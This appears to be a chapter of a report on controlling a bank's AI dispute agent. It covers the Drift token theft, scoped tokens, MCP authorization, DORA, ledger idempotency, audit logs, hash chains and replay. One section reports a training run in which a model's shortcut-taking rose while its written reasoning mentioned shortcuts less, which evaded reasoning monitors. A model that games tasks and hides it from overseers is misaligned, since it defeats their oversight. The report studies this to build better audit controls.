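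## Integration and the theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Origin checks work only on tool calls that pass through the gateway. An attacker who steals one of the dispute agent's access tokens can send requests straight to the ledger without triggering the checks around the agent. In August 2025, someone used stolen tokens this way against customers of Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites. The attacker did not need to deceive Drift's model, because the tokens worked without it.

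### What the thief took

Drift belonged to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Customers could connect Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales contacts and support cases, and to other accounts such as email. Many of these connections used OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to data in another without sharing a password. After the person logs in and consents once, the program receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

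Salesloft hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and published Mandiant's findings in its *Trust Center*. The intruder first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and later into Drift's cloud environment, which held the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the theft, and Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, describes it from a customer's perspective.

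| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder has access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| August 8 to 18 | The intruder uses stolen tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| August 23 | Cloudflare learns that the theft affected it |
| August 28 | Google confirms that the intruder also stole tokens for Drift's email connection |
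| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 16 | Drift comes back online, at first without some of its connections |
| September 30 | Mandiant finishes its investigation |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, also puts the number above 700 in its *Cybersecurity Alert* on Drift. It adds that the victims included several suppliers of its member firms, so the theft could expose a broker's data even if the broker had never used Drift.

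The tokens gave access to customer records and support cases in Salesforce, to a very small number of Google email accounts and, in some cases, to the messaging service Slack. The intruder then searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse. A bank that handles disputes can have the same problem, because a customer may include a password or a full card number in her complaint. The bank should remove such details before it stores the message.

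FINRA reports that investigators blamed the token theft on earlier phishing or social engineering. Mandiant's more specific findings point to Drift's own environment. Phishing could still explain how the intruder got into GitHub. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained this in its September update, and Mandiant's final summary doesn't explain it either.

### Standing authority

How much a customer lost depended on what it had connected to Drift. The security company Sophos used Drift without a direct link to Salesforce, which greatly reduced its risk (Sophos, 2025). The software company Elastic found that one email account was exposed but its Salesforce records were not. Cloudflare had connected Drift to Salesforce so that website visitors could contact it, and the intruder copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

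Visitors to Cloudflare's site saw a chat window, with no indication that the software behind it could export every support case. Employees often don't know what such software can do either. Once an employee approves a connection, the connector has standing authority, meaning it can use the access at any time without asking again. This authority can remain after the employee changes jobs or the company stops using the product. Secureworks, a Sophos company, had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

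A bank needs a list of its connectors that records who approved each one, what it can reach and when it last used that access. The bank should remove unused connectors. It can also restrict which network addresses a connector's requests may come from. Salesloft published the addresses that Drift used and told customers to treat requests from anywhere else as suspect. A customer that already accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have blocked the thief, unless the thief could send requests from Drift's own servers.

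Similar thefts have continued. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* on Klue, a sales intelligence company, describes an intruder who used one service account's credential to get into Klue's systems in June 2026. The intruder took customers' OAuth tokens and copied data from their Salesforce accounts. More than a dozen organizations, including the password manager LastPass, confirmed that the theft affected them.

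### How an agent should get access

The dispute agent's identity should give it no access by itself. A named person, such as the manager of the disputes team, should delegate a defined part of the bank's authority to the agent. When that person leaves, the agent should get no new tokens until the bank names a successor.

For each step of a case, the agent then gets a token with narrow limits. The token for reading transactions in the lamp dispute could look like this:

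| Part of the token | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The dispute agent | Confusion between the agent's actions and an employee's |
| Delegated by | Manager of the disputes team | Access for which nobody is answerable |
| Scope | Read this cardholder's recent transactions | Posting a credit or opening her mortgage file |
| Recipient | The transaction system | Use of the token at any other system |
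| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Use of an old token that somebody finds later |

OAuth scopes are usually broad labels, such as permission to read files, so the bank has to add the restriction to one cardholder itself.

Short lifetimes greatly reduce the number of tokens worth stealing. Suppose each of the bank's 10,000 monthly disputes needs six tokens, spread evenly over a 30-day month of 43,200 minutes. The number valid at any moment is

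60,000 × 15 / 43,200 ≈ 21

If each case instead had one token that lasted until the case closed, about 5,000 tokens would be valid at once. Expiry offers little protection against a thief who gets a valid token, since the attacker took Cloudflare's data in three minutes. A thief who steals a refresh token can keep requesting new access tokens, so their expiry offers no protection.

The bank should keep refresh tokens and other long-lasting credentials in a broker, a separate program that issues short-lived ones. The model writes only the request to list transactions. After the gateway allows the request, the connector gets a token from the broker and attaches it to the request, so the token never enters the model's text. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also recommends keeping credentials in the service that needs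 them.

A broker is also an attractive target. Drift's cloud environment acted much like one for hundreds of companies, so one intrusion exposed them all. A bank that runs its own broker avoids sharing a target with other companies, but it has to protect the broker at least as well as the ledger.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools. The agent's side of the connection is the client and the connector is the server. Under the current version, of July 28, 2026, authorization is optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). If developers include it for a connector reached over the web, it works as follows:

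1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the location of the authorization server, the program that issues tokens. It should also list the scopes the request needs.
2. The client asks the authorization server for a token and names the MCP server that will receive it. If the client acts for a user, the user logs in and consents.
3. The client sends the token with every request.
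4. The MCP server checks that the token was meant for it. It must not accept or pass on any other token.

The last rule prevents a connector from reusing a token meant for another system. According to the security notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), this protection works only if the authorization server supports it. The rule would not have helped Drift's customers, because the thief used Salesforce tokens to access Salesforce itself.

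Under the protocol, clients should request only the scopes they need, but their access can still grow during a long task and never shrink. If a server refuses a call because the token's scope is too narrow, the client should normally request a new token that covers both its earlier scopes and the missing one. This saves a personal assistant's user from having to keep approving the same access. The dispute agent acts for the bank itself, and the protocol lets such a client stop instead of requesting more access. The bank should choose that option, as it does when the gateway refuses a call.

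The protocol does not specify how an authorization server should work internally, so a bank still has to decide how long tokens last and who may delegate authority. These decisions become harder when several companies are involved. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment is more complex than an arrangement between a user and an application, and can cross organizational boundaries.

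### NIST's work on agent identity

The US standards agency NIST is working on the questions that MCP leaves open. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents, and propose a project to adapt existing identity systems for agents, as Biometric Update reports in *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

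NIST followed it with two articles. In August, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) made the case for a strong identity foundation for agents, and in October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) covered the design of the systems that manage those identities. The NCCoE is still asking for comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and promises further resources on a rolling basis. A bank can use this material when designing its own system but can't yet certify an agent against it.

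In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens in federal cloud systems, according to Jadhav (2026) in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. They are written for government agencies and their cloud providers, but a bank could ask its own suppliers whether they follow the guidelines.

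### Suspending an agent

Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other software with an API key, a long-lasting code that works much like a password. Salesloft had to ask those customers to revoke each key themselves. Cloudflare learned of the theft three days after the first revocation. It then disabled Drift's account in its Salesforce system, revoked the associated secrets and removed all Salesloft software. A bank should know beforehand which credentials a supplier can revoke and which its own staff must.

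To suspend the dispute agent, the bank should first stop the orchestrator from starting new steps and have the gateway block every call. It should then revoke the agent's refresh tokens as well as its access tokens, because anyone holding a valid refresh token can use it to get new access. Some systems check a token's signature and expiry time but not whether the issuer has revoked it, so a revoked access token may still work there until it expires, which takes at most 15 minutes with the 15-minute tokens above.

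A system may also open a session when it accepts a token and keep it open after the token expires. The bank has to close these sessions separately. After the Klue theft, FINRA advised ending active sessions as well as revoking tokens, and Larsen and colleagues recommended time limits on Salesforce sessions.

Neither step stops an action already under way. The ledger may still process a credit that the agent requested a second before the suspension. The bank therefore has to list every call without a confirmed result and check each one with the system that received it. Du and colleagues warn against reporting a cancellation as complete before that system has confirmed it.

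Suspension also interrupts legitimate work. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators had found no malicious activity in it. Salesloft's users could no longer log their activities to Salesforce, and Salesloft had to reconcile each customer's data before reconnecting. If the bank suspends its agent, shops will keep replying and the legal deadlines will keep running, so employees need access to the saved cases from the first day.

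### Suppliers under DORA

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys technology services from a supplier remains fully responsible for its own legal obligations. It must assess the supplier before signing and keep a register of all its technology service contracts. Each contract must cover matters such as where the supplier processes data, what help it gives after an incident and when the firm may end the contract.

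The duties are stricter if the service supports what DORA calls a critical or important function. The firm then needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan to stop using it without disrupting the firm's business. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its service.

A supplier that runs a bank's dispute agent could well fall into the stricter category, because the agent moves money and has to meet legal deadlines. The supplier of a chat window on the bank's website probably would not, since the bank could manage without the window for weeks. But Drift was a chat product, and its tokens gave access to entire collections of support cases. A bank that sorts suppliers only by how much it depends on them will not examine such a connector closely enough. DORA separately requires firms to limit access to what approved activities need, so a bank can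 restrict a chat product's token under this rule whatever the supplier's category.

The register may also omit outside products that can read suppliers' records. Suppose a bank's printing company uses Drift on its own website and keeps its correspondence with the bank in Salesforce. The theft could expose that correspondence, but the bank's register probably wouldn't list Drift because Drift provides no part of the printing service. The bank could ask its suppliers which outside products can read the records they hold about it.

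### Systems built for one careful operator

Some of a bank's own systems are harder to connect safely than Salesforce. An old ledger may have been designed for one trained clerk at a terminal, who waits for each screen and notices when something looks wrong. An agent can send many commands at once, and it may be working on the same case as an employee.

Suppose an employee opens the lamp dispute while the agent is about to post the approved credit. Both check the ledger and find no credit for this case. Both then post $240, and the customer receives $480. The guard on Post credit requires that the bank has posted no other credit in the case, which was true when each of them checked.

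Du and colleagues deal with this kind of conflict at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. Their agents help scientists operate instruments that can be damaged if two programs send commands at once. The paper recommends practices from the facility's deployments but doesn't measure how many errors those practices prevent.

The main recommendation is to divide the connector in two. One part communicates with the agent and can handle several requests at a time. The other, a separate worker, sends commands to the instrument and waits for each to finish before sending the next. In one deployed version, the agent can read a motor's position during a scan, but the system refuses commands to move it because the scan occupies the only slot for changes.

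The worker also needs a lock, which lets only one user at a time change an instrument. Du and colleagues recommend that the lock record its owner, expire safely if the owner's program fails, and allow a human operator to take over. Ordinary code checks every argument against fixed limits before a command reaches the hardware. The program running the agent asks a person to confirm consequential or irreversible actions. Each tool should perform a whole operation where possible, so that the agent requests an image at a given location instead of moving motors and opening shutters itself.

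These protections apply only to commands that go through the worker. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their queue can't detect an operator moving a motor by hand or a second program contacting the hardware directly. The same connector has no approval step of its own, so if a developer links it to an agent program that also lacks one, the agent can move hardware without anyone's review. The facility's particle accelerator has no single queue. There, the designers limit most of the agents' work to reading and allow changes only to listed settings within set ranges.

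The bank's lock should cover the disputed charge, and it must apply to employees' screens as well as to the agent. Handling credits one at a time would not slow the bank down. Even if all 10,000 monthly disputes ended in a credit and each credit took five seconds, the worker would be busy for only about 14 hours a month.

### A credit that times out

A lock prevents two users from acting at once, but it can't prevent one user from acting twice. Suppose the ledger is slow on the day the employee approves the $240 credit:

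| Time | Event | Credit posted |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The connector sends the credit | $0 |
| 10:00:30 | The connector stops waiting for a reply | $0 |
| 10:00:31 | The agent checks the ledger and finds no credit | $0 |
| 10:00:32 | The connector sends the credit again | $0 |
| 10:00:40 | The ledger processes the first request | $240 |
| 10:00:41 | The ledger processes the second request | $480 |

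Checking the ledger did not help because the first request was still in transit. Du and colleagues point out that the other system may have accepted a request even if no reply arrives.

A unique request key, the idempotency key from Li's experiments, prevents the second payment. The orchestrator creates a key for this credit, such as "case 58213, credit 1", and sends it with both requests. At 10:00:40 the ledger posts $240 and stores the key with the result. When the second request arrives at 10:00:41, the ledger finds the key and returns the earlier result without posting anything.

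This works only if the bank gets several details right. The orchestrator has to save the key before sending the first request, or a crash could erase it and the retry would carry a new one. The model should not generate the key, since it might produce a different one on the second attempt. The ledger must store the key and post the credit as a single operation, so a failure can't leave one without the other. It also has to keep keys longer than any case can stay open. If it deleted them after a day, a retry on a case that resumed later in the week would pay the customer again. The ledger should reject a request that repeats a key with a different amount, because something has changed since the employee's approval.

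If an old ledger has no field for such a key, the worker can keep the list of keys itself, provided that every credit goes through the worker. If the worker crashes after the ledger has posted a credit but before recording the result, it will find a key with no outcome when it restarts. It should not send the credit again. It should keep the charge locked and pass the case to an employee, who can wait until the ledger has processed all its pending requests and then check whether the customer has her $240.

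## Audit logs and the US record rules for broker-dealers

An employee who takes over a half-finished credit needs a record of what the agent has done, and so does an auditor who examines the case a year later. US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, face some of the most detailed rules on keeping such records. The main one is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which dates from 1948. It doesn't cover a bank's card disputes, but a bank can borrow from its design.

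### What broker-dealers must keep

The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets a different period for each type of record. These are some of them:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily trade records and ledgers | Six years |
| Business messages sent and received, with any approvals | Three years |
| Terms of a customer's account | Six years after the account closes |
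| Compliance and procedures manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports that look for unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months, unless the firm can regenerate them on request |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm |

The US record rule for broker-dealers requires a firm to keep the messages its agent sends to customers, and any approvals of them, for three years. The rule does not mention prompts, tool calls or model versions, so a firm could keep every message and still be unable to explain why its agent sent it.

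A firm that keeps its records electronically can use either storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or ordinary storage with a complete audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also allow the firm to re-create the original record. The SEC's amendments in the Federal Register (2022) cover both options. According to the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), the audit trail option reflects two decades of advances in recordkeeping technology.

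Suppose an employee finds that a record lists a $240 credit as $420. If the record is in unalterable storage, she adds a correction and the wrong entry stays. With an audit trail, she changes the figure itself, and the system keeps the old one in its history. Unalterable storage is easier to trust, but a password stored there by mistake can't be removed until the retention period ends. An audit trail is more flexible, but an administrator who can switch off the software that records changes can defeat it.

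Both options protect a record after the firm has created it. The rule also requires automatic checks that the storage process is complete and accurate, but those checks can't find a tool call that never reached the storage system.

A firm may store its records with an outside company, but it remains responsible for them and must be able to produce them promptly for examiners. A bank whose supplier runs the dispute agent should likewise be able to get the agent's logs without the supplier's help.

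### FINRA on tracking agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published on December 9, 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant chapter, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, how to monitor its access to systems and data, and where a person should oversee it. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version a firm used and when.

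FINRA presents all of this as matters to consider. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, who co-leads FINRA's work on generative AI, describes the agents that firms are exploring, from those that talk to customers to those that execute trades. His post creates no new requirements either, but existing rules still apply. A firm that fails to keep a business message sent by an agent breaks Rule 17a-4, just as it would if an employee had sent the message.

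FINRA has picked the right subjects, but a firm still has to decide which events to log, in how much detail and for how long.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. Developers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant.

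Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organizations that use these systems. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

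None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the start date at December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product laws. The sensitive uses include assessing loan applications, for which the original date was August 2026, according to Euronews (2025). A system in use before its start date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

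An EU bank's default score is therefore high-risk, but its dispute agent probably isn't, because the list has no category for card disputes. If so, the law would require logs for the default score but not for the dispute agent, which moves money and is harder to reconstruct.

### A log of the lamp dispute

The record of a default score needs to contain only the input x, the version of f and the score y. An auditor can check an entry by running the same version on the same input and comparing the new score with y.

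A dispute agent's log has to cover every step. For the lamp that never arrived, it could look like this, with D1 to D3 standing for stored documents:

| No. | Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mar 2, 09:14:05 | Orchestrator | Opens case 58213, a card dispute, for cardholder 4471; stores her message as D1 |
| 2 | 09:14:06 | Orchestrator | Loads model version 2026-01-15, instructions version 12 and gateway rules version 31 |
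| 3 | 09:14:07 | Token broker | Issues a 15-minute token to read cardholder 4471's transactions; the disputes manager delegated the authority |
| 4 | 09:14:11 | Gateway | Allows list_transactions(case 58213) |
| 5 | 09:14:12 | Connector | Returns two charges of $240: no. 301 on February 10 and no. 318 on February 19 |
| 6 | 15:40:22 | Orchestrator | Stores the customer's answer that she means no. 318 as D2 |
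| 7 | 15:40:30 | Gateway | Allows ask_shop_for_proof(charge 318) |
| 8 | Mar 6, 11:02:48 | Connector | Stores the shop's receipt as D3 |
| 9 | 11:03:10 | Connector | Returns the customer's address on file |
| 10 | 11:03:25 | Orchestrator | Stores the model's output: the addresses differ; it proposes post_credit(case 58213) |
| 11 | 11:03:26 | Gateway | Holds the call under rule 9, because the ledger amount of $240 exceeds $100 |
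| 12 | 13:24:40 | Review screen | Employee 27 opens D1 and D3 and approves the credit |
| 13 | 13:24:41 | Connector | Sends the credit with the key "case 58213, credit 1"; the ledger confirms posting 9920 |
| 14 | 13:24:55 | Orchestrator | Sends the outcome message, confirms the credit in the ledger and closes the case |

To save space, the table leaves out the later tokens and the question to the customer. Ordinary software writes every entry, and the model has no access to the log. If the model reports a credit that the ledger never confirmed, the auditor can see that the model's stored message doesn't match the connector's entry.

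*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI systems share work, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. The paper proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, what happened at each point of human oversight and who was responsible for the final decision. It illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and a legal case about Air Canada's chatbot, so there is no measurement yet of how much the extra entries help investigators. They would add little burden in a dispute, though. Entry 12 records which documents the employee opened, and without this detail an auditor couldn't distinguish a review of the receipt from a quick click on "approve".

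### Reconstructing the credit

An auditor should start from the ledger, because a sample drawn from the log would contain only credits that somebody had logged. Suppose she picks posting 9920, a credit of $240. She can work backward from it:

1. The key in entry 13 links the posting to case 58213, and a search for the same key shows that the ledger posted the credit only once.
2. Entry 12 identifies the employee who approved it. Staff records show whether she had the authority to approve $240 that day.
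3. Entry 11 shows that the gateway held the call. The auditor retrieves version 31 of the rules and confirms that rule 9 would hold a credit of this size.
4. Entries 5 and 6 show where the amount came from and why the agent chose the later charge. Without entry 6, she couldn't rule out that the agent had guessed.
5. The receipt in D3 and the address in entry 9 are the evidence for the claim. She compares them herself.
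6. The record of the token for the posting shows who delegated the authority to credit the account.

She now knows who and what produced the credit, when, with what authority and on what data. She never has to trust the agent's own description, and she can check several entries against records outside the log, such as the ledger, staff files and the shop's email. If the bank uses a language model for this work, an instruction hidden in the shop's PDF could mislead that model too.

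### How a hash chain reveals changes

The reconstruction is worth little if somebody could have edited the log. A hash chain makes most edits visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short value, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a different text with the same value. Each entry's value depends on the entry itself and on the value before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry and hᵢ is its value in the chain. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output has 256 bits. A toy function is enough to show the principle. Let H(h, e) be the remainder when 31h + e is divided by 1,009, and let the chain start from h₀ = 1. Three entries, reduced to numbers, then give:

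| Entry | Meaning | eᵢ | Calculation | hᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes a credit of $240 | 240 | 31 × 1 + 240 = 271 | 271 |
| 2 | Employee 27 approves | 27 | 31 × 271 + 27 = 8,428 | 356 |
| 3 | Ledger posts $240 | 240 | 31 × 356 + 240 = 11,276 | 177 |

Suppose someone later changes the approver from employee 27 to employee 72. The auditor recalculates the second value and gets 401, but the log contains 356. If the forger replaces 356 with 401, the third value no longer fits, because it should now be 563 instead of 177. The chain also reveals an entry that someone has removed from the middle, inserted or moved. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since an approver with the number 1,036 would produce the same value as employee 27.)

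A hash chain misses four kinds of problem:

- A forger who controls the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every later value. The chain then ends in 563 and is perfectly consistent.
- Someone can delete the ending. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and the case looks as if the credit never went out.
- The chain can't show an event that nobody recorded. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion straight to the hosting provider, so a log at a gateway would have contained nothing about it.
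- An entry can be false from the start. If the connector records a credit of $240 but sends $420, the chain preserves the wrong figure faithfully.

Outside anchoring helps detect forged histories and deleted endings. The bank regularly sends the latest value to someone who can't change the log and whose copy the bank can't change, such as its external auditor. If the auditor holds the value 177, a chain that ends in 563 or stops at 356 won't match. Entries made since the last anchor remain unprotected. At 14 entries per case and 10,000 disputes a month, the bank writes about 194 entries an hour, so an hourly anchor leaves up to 194 unprotected, and an anchor every minute leaves about three.

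Unrecorded events need other controls. The gateway should write its entry before it releases a call, and refuse the call if the log is unavailable. A log failure then stops the agent, which is reasonable for credits but perhaps excessive for reading an address. The bank should also compare the log with the ledger every day. A credit with no log entry could come from a stolen token, as the requests in the Drift thefts did.

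A hash chain by itself also wouldn't meet the audit trail option in Rule 17a-4. It can show that somebody changed a record, but the firm must be able to re-create the original, which requires a protected copy.

### Why a log is not a replay

A log records what happened when a task ran, while a replay runs the task again and should produce the same result. Rule 17a-4 allows something like a replay for reports of unusual account activity, since a firm may regenerate them on request instead of storing them. If the firm has since changed its software, it must explain the changes that affected the report. A bank could also regenerate a default score instead of storing it, as long as it kept the model and its inputs.

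The dispute agent is much harder to replay. Its supplier may have retired the model, and the ledger now contains the credit the agent was deciding whether to post. The bank can solve the second problem by giving the agent the logged tool results instead of live ones, but the model's output can still differ from the original.

Developers can reduce randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so identical inputs should in theory produce identical outputs. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He asked a Qwen3 model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace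 as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause was that servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round at each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one is selected. He rewrote the relevant calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the modified version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A bank that runs a model on its own servers could accept that delay, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the supplier to offer the modified version.

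The differences can affect results as well as wording. Atil and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight common tasks with settings meant to remove randomness. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Both experiments tested single answers. An agent's runs could diverge more because each step builds on the last.

The bank therefore has to store the model's original outputs, because it can't count on regenerating them. With those outputs and the logged tool results, it can replay the ordinary software exactly. For example, it can feed the proposed credit to version 31 of the gateway's rules and confirm that the gateway holds it. The bank can also run the model again to estimate how often the agent would make the same decision. If the agent credits the customer in 19 of 20 new runs, the original decision was typical.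 If it does so in only 11, it was almost as likely to decide the other way, and the bank should probably send similar cases to an employee.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor will want to use it to explain a decision. In the lamp case, the model might write that the credit is justified because the addresses differ. The auditor can confirm that the addresses differ, but not that the difference caused the decision.

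*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that shows how far a model's written reasoning can diverge from what it does. Developers often penalize a model for taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. In this run, the penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

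According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. Such words stayed about as frequent in a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

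If the 26% is the increase in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The run was small and not part of a production model, so the exact shares are weak evidence about the models that banks use. But even before the penalty had any effect, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned in the reasoning.

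A bank could create similar pressure without training a model. If its staff keep rewriting the agent's instructions until the logged reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the agent may behave the same but write less about what it does. The bank should judge new instructions by the agent's actions.

Reasoning is still worth logging because it gives investigators leads. If the logged reasoning includes a plan to skip the address check, an auditor should look at what the model did next. Reasoning that includes no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model complied. Investigators at Anthropic therefore treat reasoning transcripts cautiously, and also examine how a model's behavior changes in similar runs or when they remove part of the setup.

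A bank can do the same. Suppose an auditor suspects that the agent is more likely to refuse claims from customers who write poor English, although its reasoning never mentions language. She takes 400 closed cases, has someone rewrite each customer's message in fluent English without changing the facts, and runs both versions through the agent in a test environment. If the agent refuses 72 of the original claims and 40 of the rewritten ones, the wording affected its decisions.

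### Privacy, secrets and deletion

The argument for logging everything is that nobody knows in advance which details investigators will need, and storage is cheap enough to allow it. If each dispute takes two megabytes, including PDFs, 10,000 disputes a month add up to about 1.4 terabytes over six years, which fits on one ordinary disk.

That disk would also hold 720,000 customers' complaints, including where they shop and which doctors they see. Limiting the agent to one cardholder's records achieves little if hundreds of employees can search a log that covers every customer. The bank should give investigators access for specific cases and log each time someone reads an entry.

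Passwords and access tokens should never enter the log. The sample log records that the broker issued a token but not the token itself, so a thief couldn't use the entry to reach the ledger. Customers' messages are harder to clean because people paste secrets into them, as Cloudflare's customers did, and software that searches for secrets will miss some. If the bank later found a secret in unalterable storage, it couldn't remove the secret and would have to cancel it instead.

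Duties to delete personal data conflict with keeping a complete log. EU data protection law requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need, and customers can request deletion unless another law requires the firm to keep the data. If the log is a hash chain, deleting an entry breaks the chain.

The bank can avoid this by storing documents separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. When it deletes the shop's receipt, the hash stays and every later value in the chain still verifies. An auditor can see that a receipt existed and when it arrived, but can no longer read it. If the deleted data was short or predictable, someone may be able to recover it by hashing guesses until one matches. A thief who knows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number has only about 100,000 valid numbers to try, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. To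 prevent this, the bank should add a long random number to each document before hashing it, store that number with the document and delete the two together. The bank's lawyers should determine whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data.

With this design, the bank can keep different parts of the log for different periods. The amounts, versions, gateway decisions, approvals and hashes contain little that would embarrass a customer, and the bank can keep them for as long as any record rule requires. It could delete the messages, receipts and model outputs once the customer and the shop can no longer reopen the case, unless a law requires it to keep them longer. If it deleted them after one year, the full text of about 120,000 disputes would be at risk at any time instead of 720,000. The bank could no longer re-examine the evidence in older cases, so it should first set aside a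 sample, with names and account numbers removed, for testing future versions of the agent.

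## Human approval in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions can prevent mistakes that an audit log could only explain afterwards. Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions without that approval. The Utah Department of Commerce described the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 6, 2026). Doctronic, which makes the system, already ran a health chatbot and offered video visits with doctors.

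### What Utah allowed

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as Perrone explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah addressed its own laws with a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract under which the state doesn't enforce certain rules while a company tests a technology. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

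The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the pilot's terms. The state takes no action against Doctronic for unlicensed prescribing, or against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running on December 1, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

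The system can renew about 190 medicines, including contraceptives and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It can only extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, without changing the dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that patients need blood tests to use safely.

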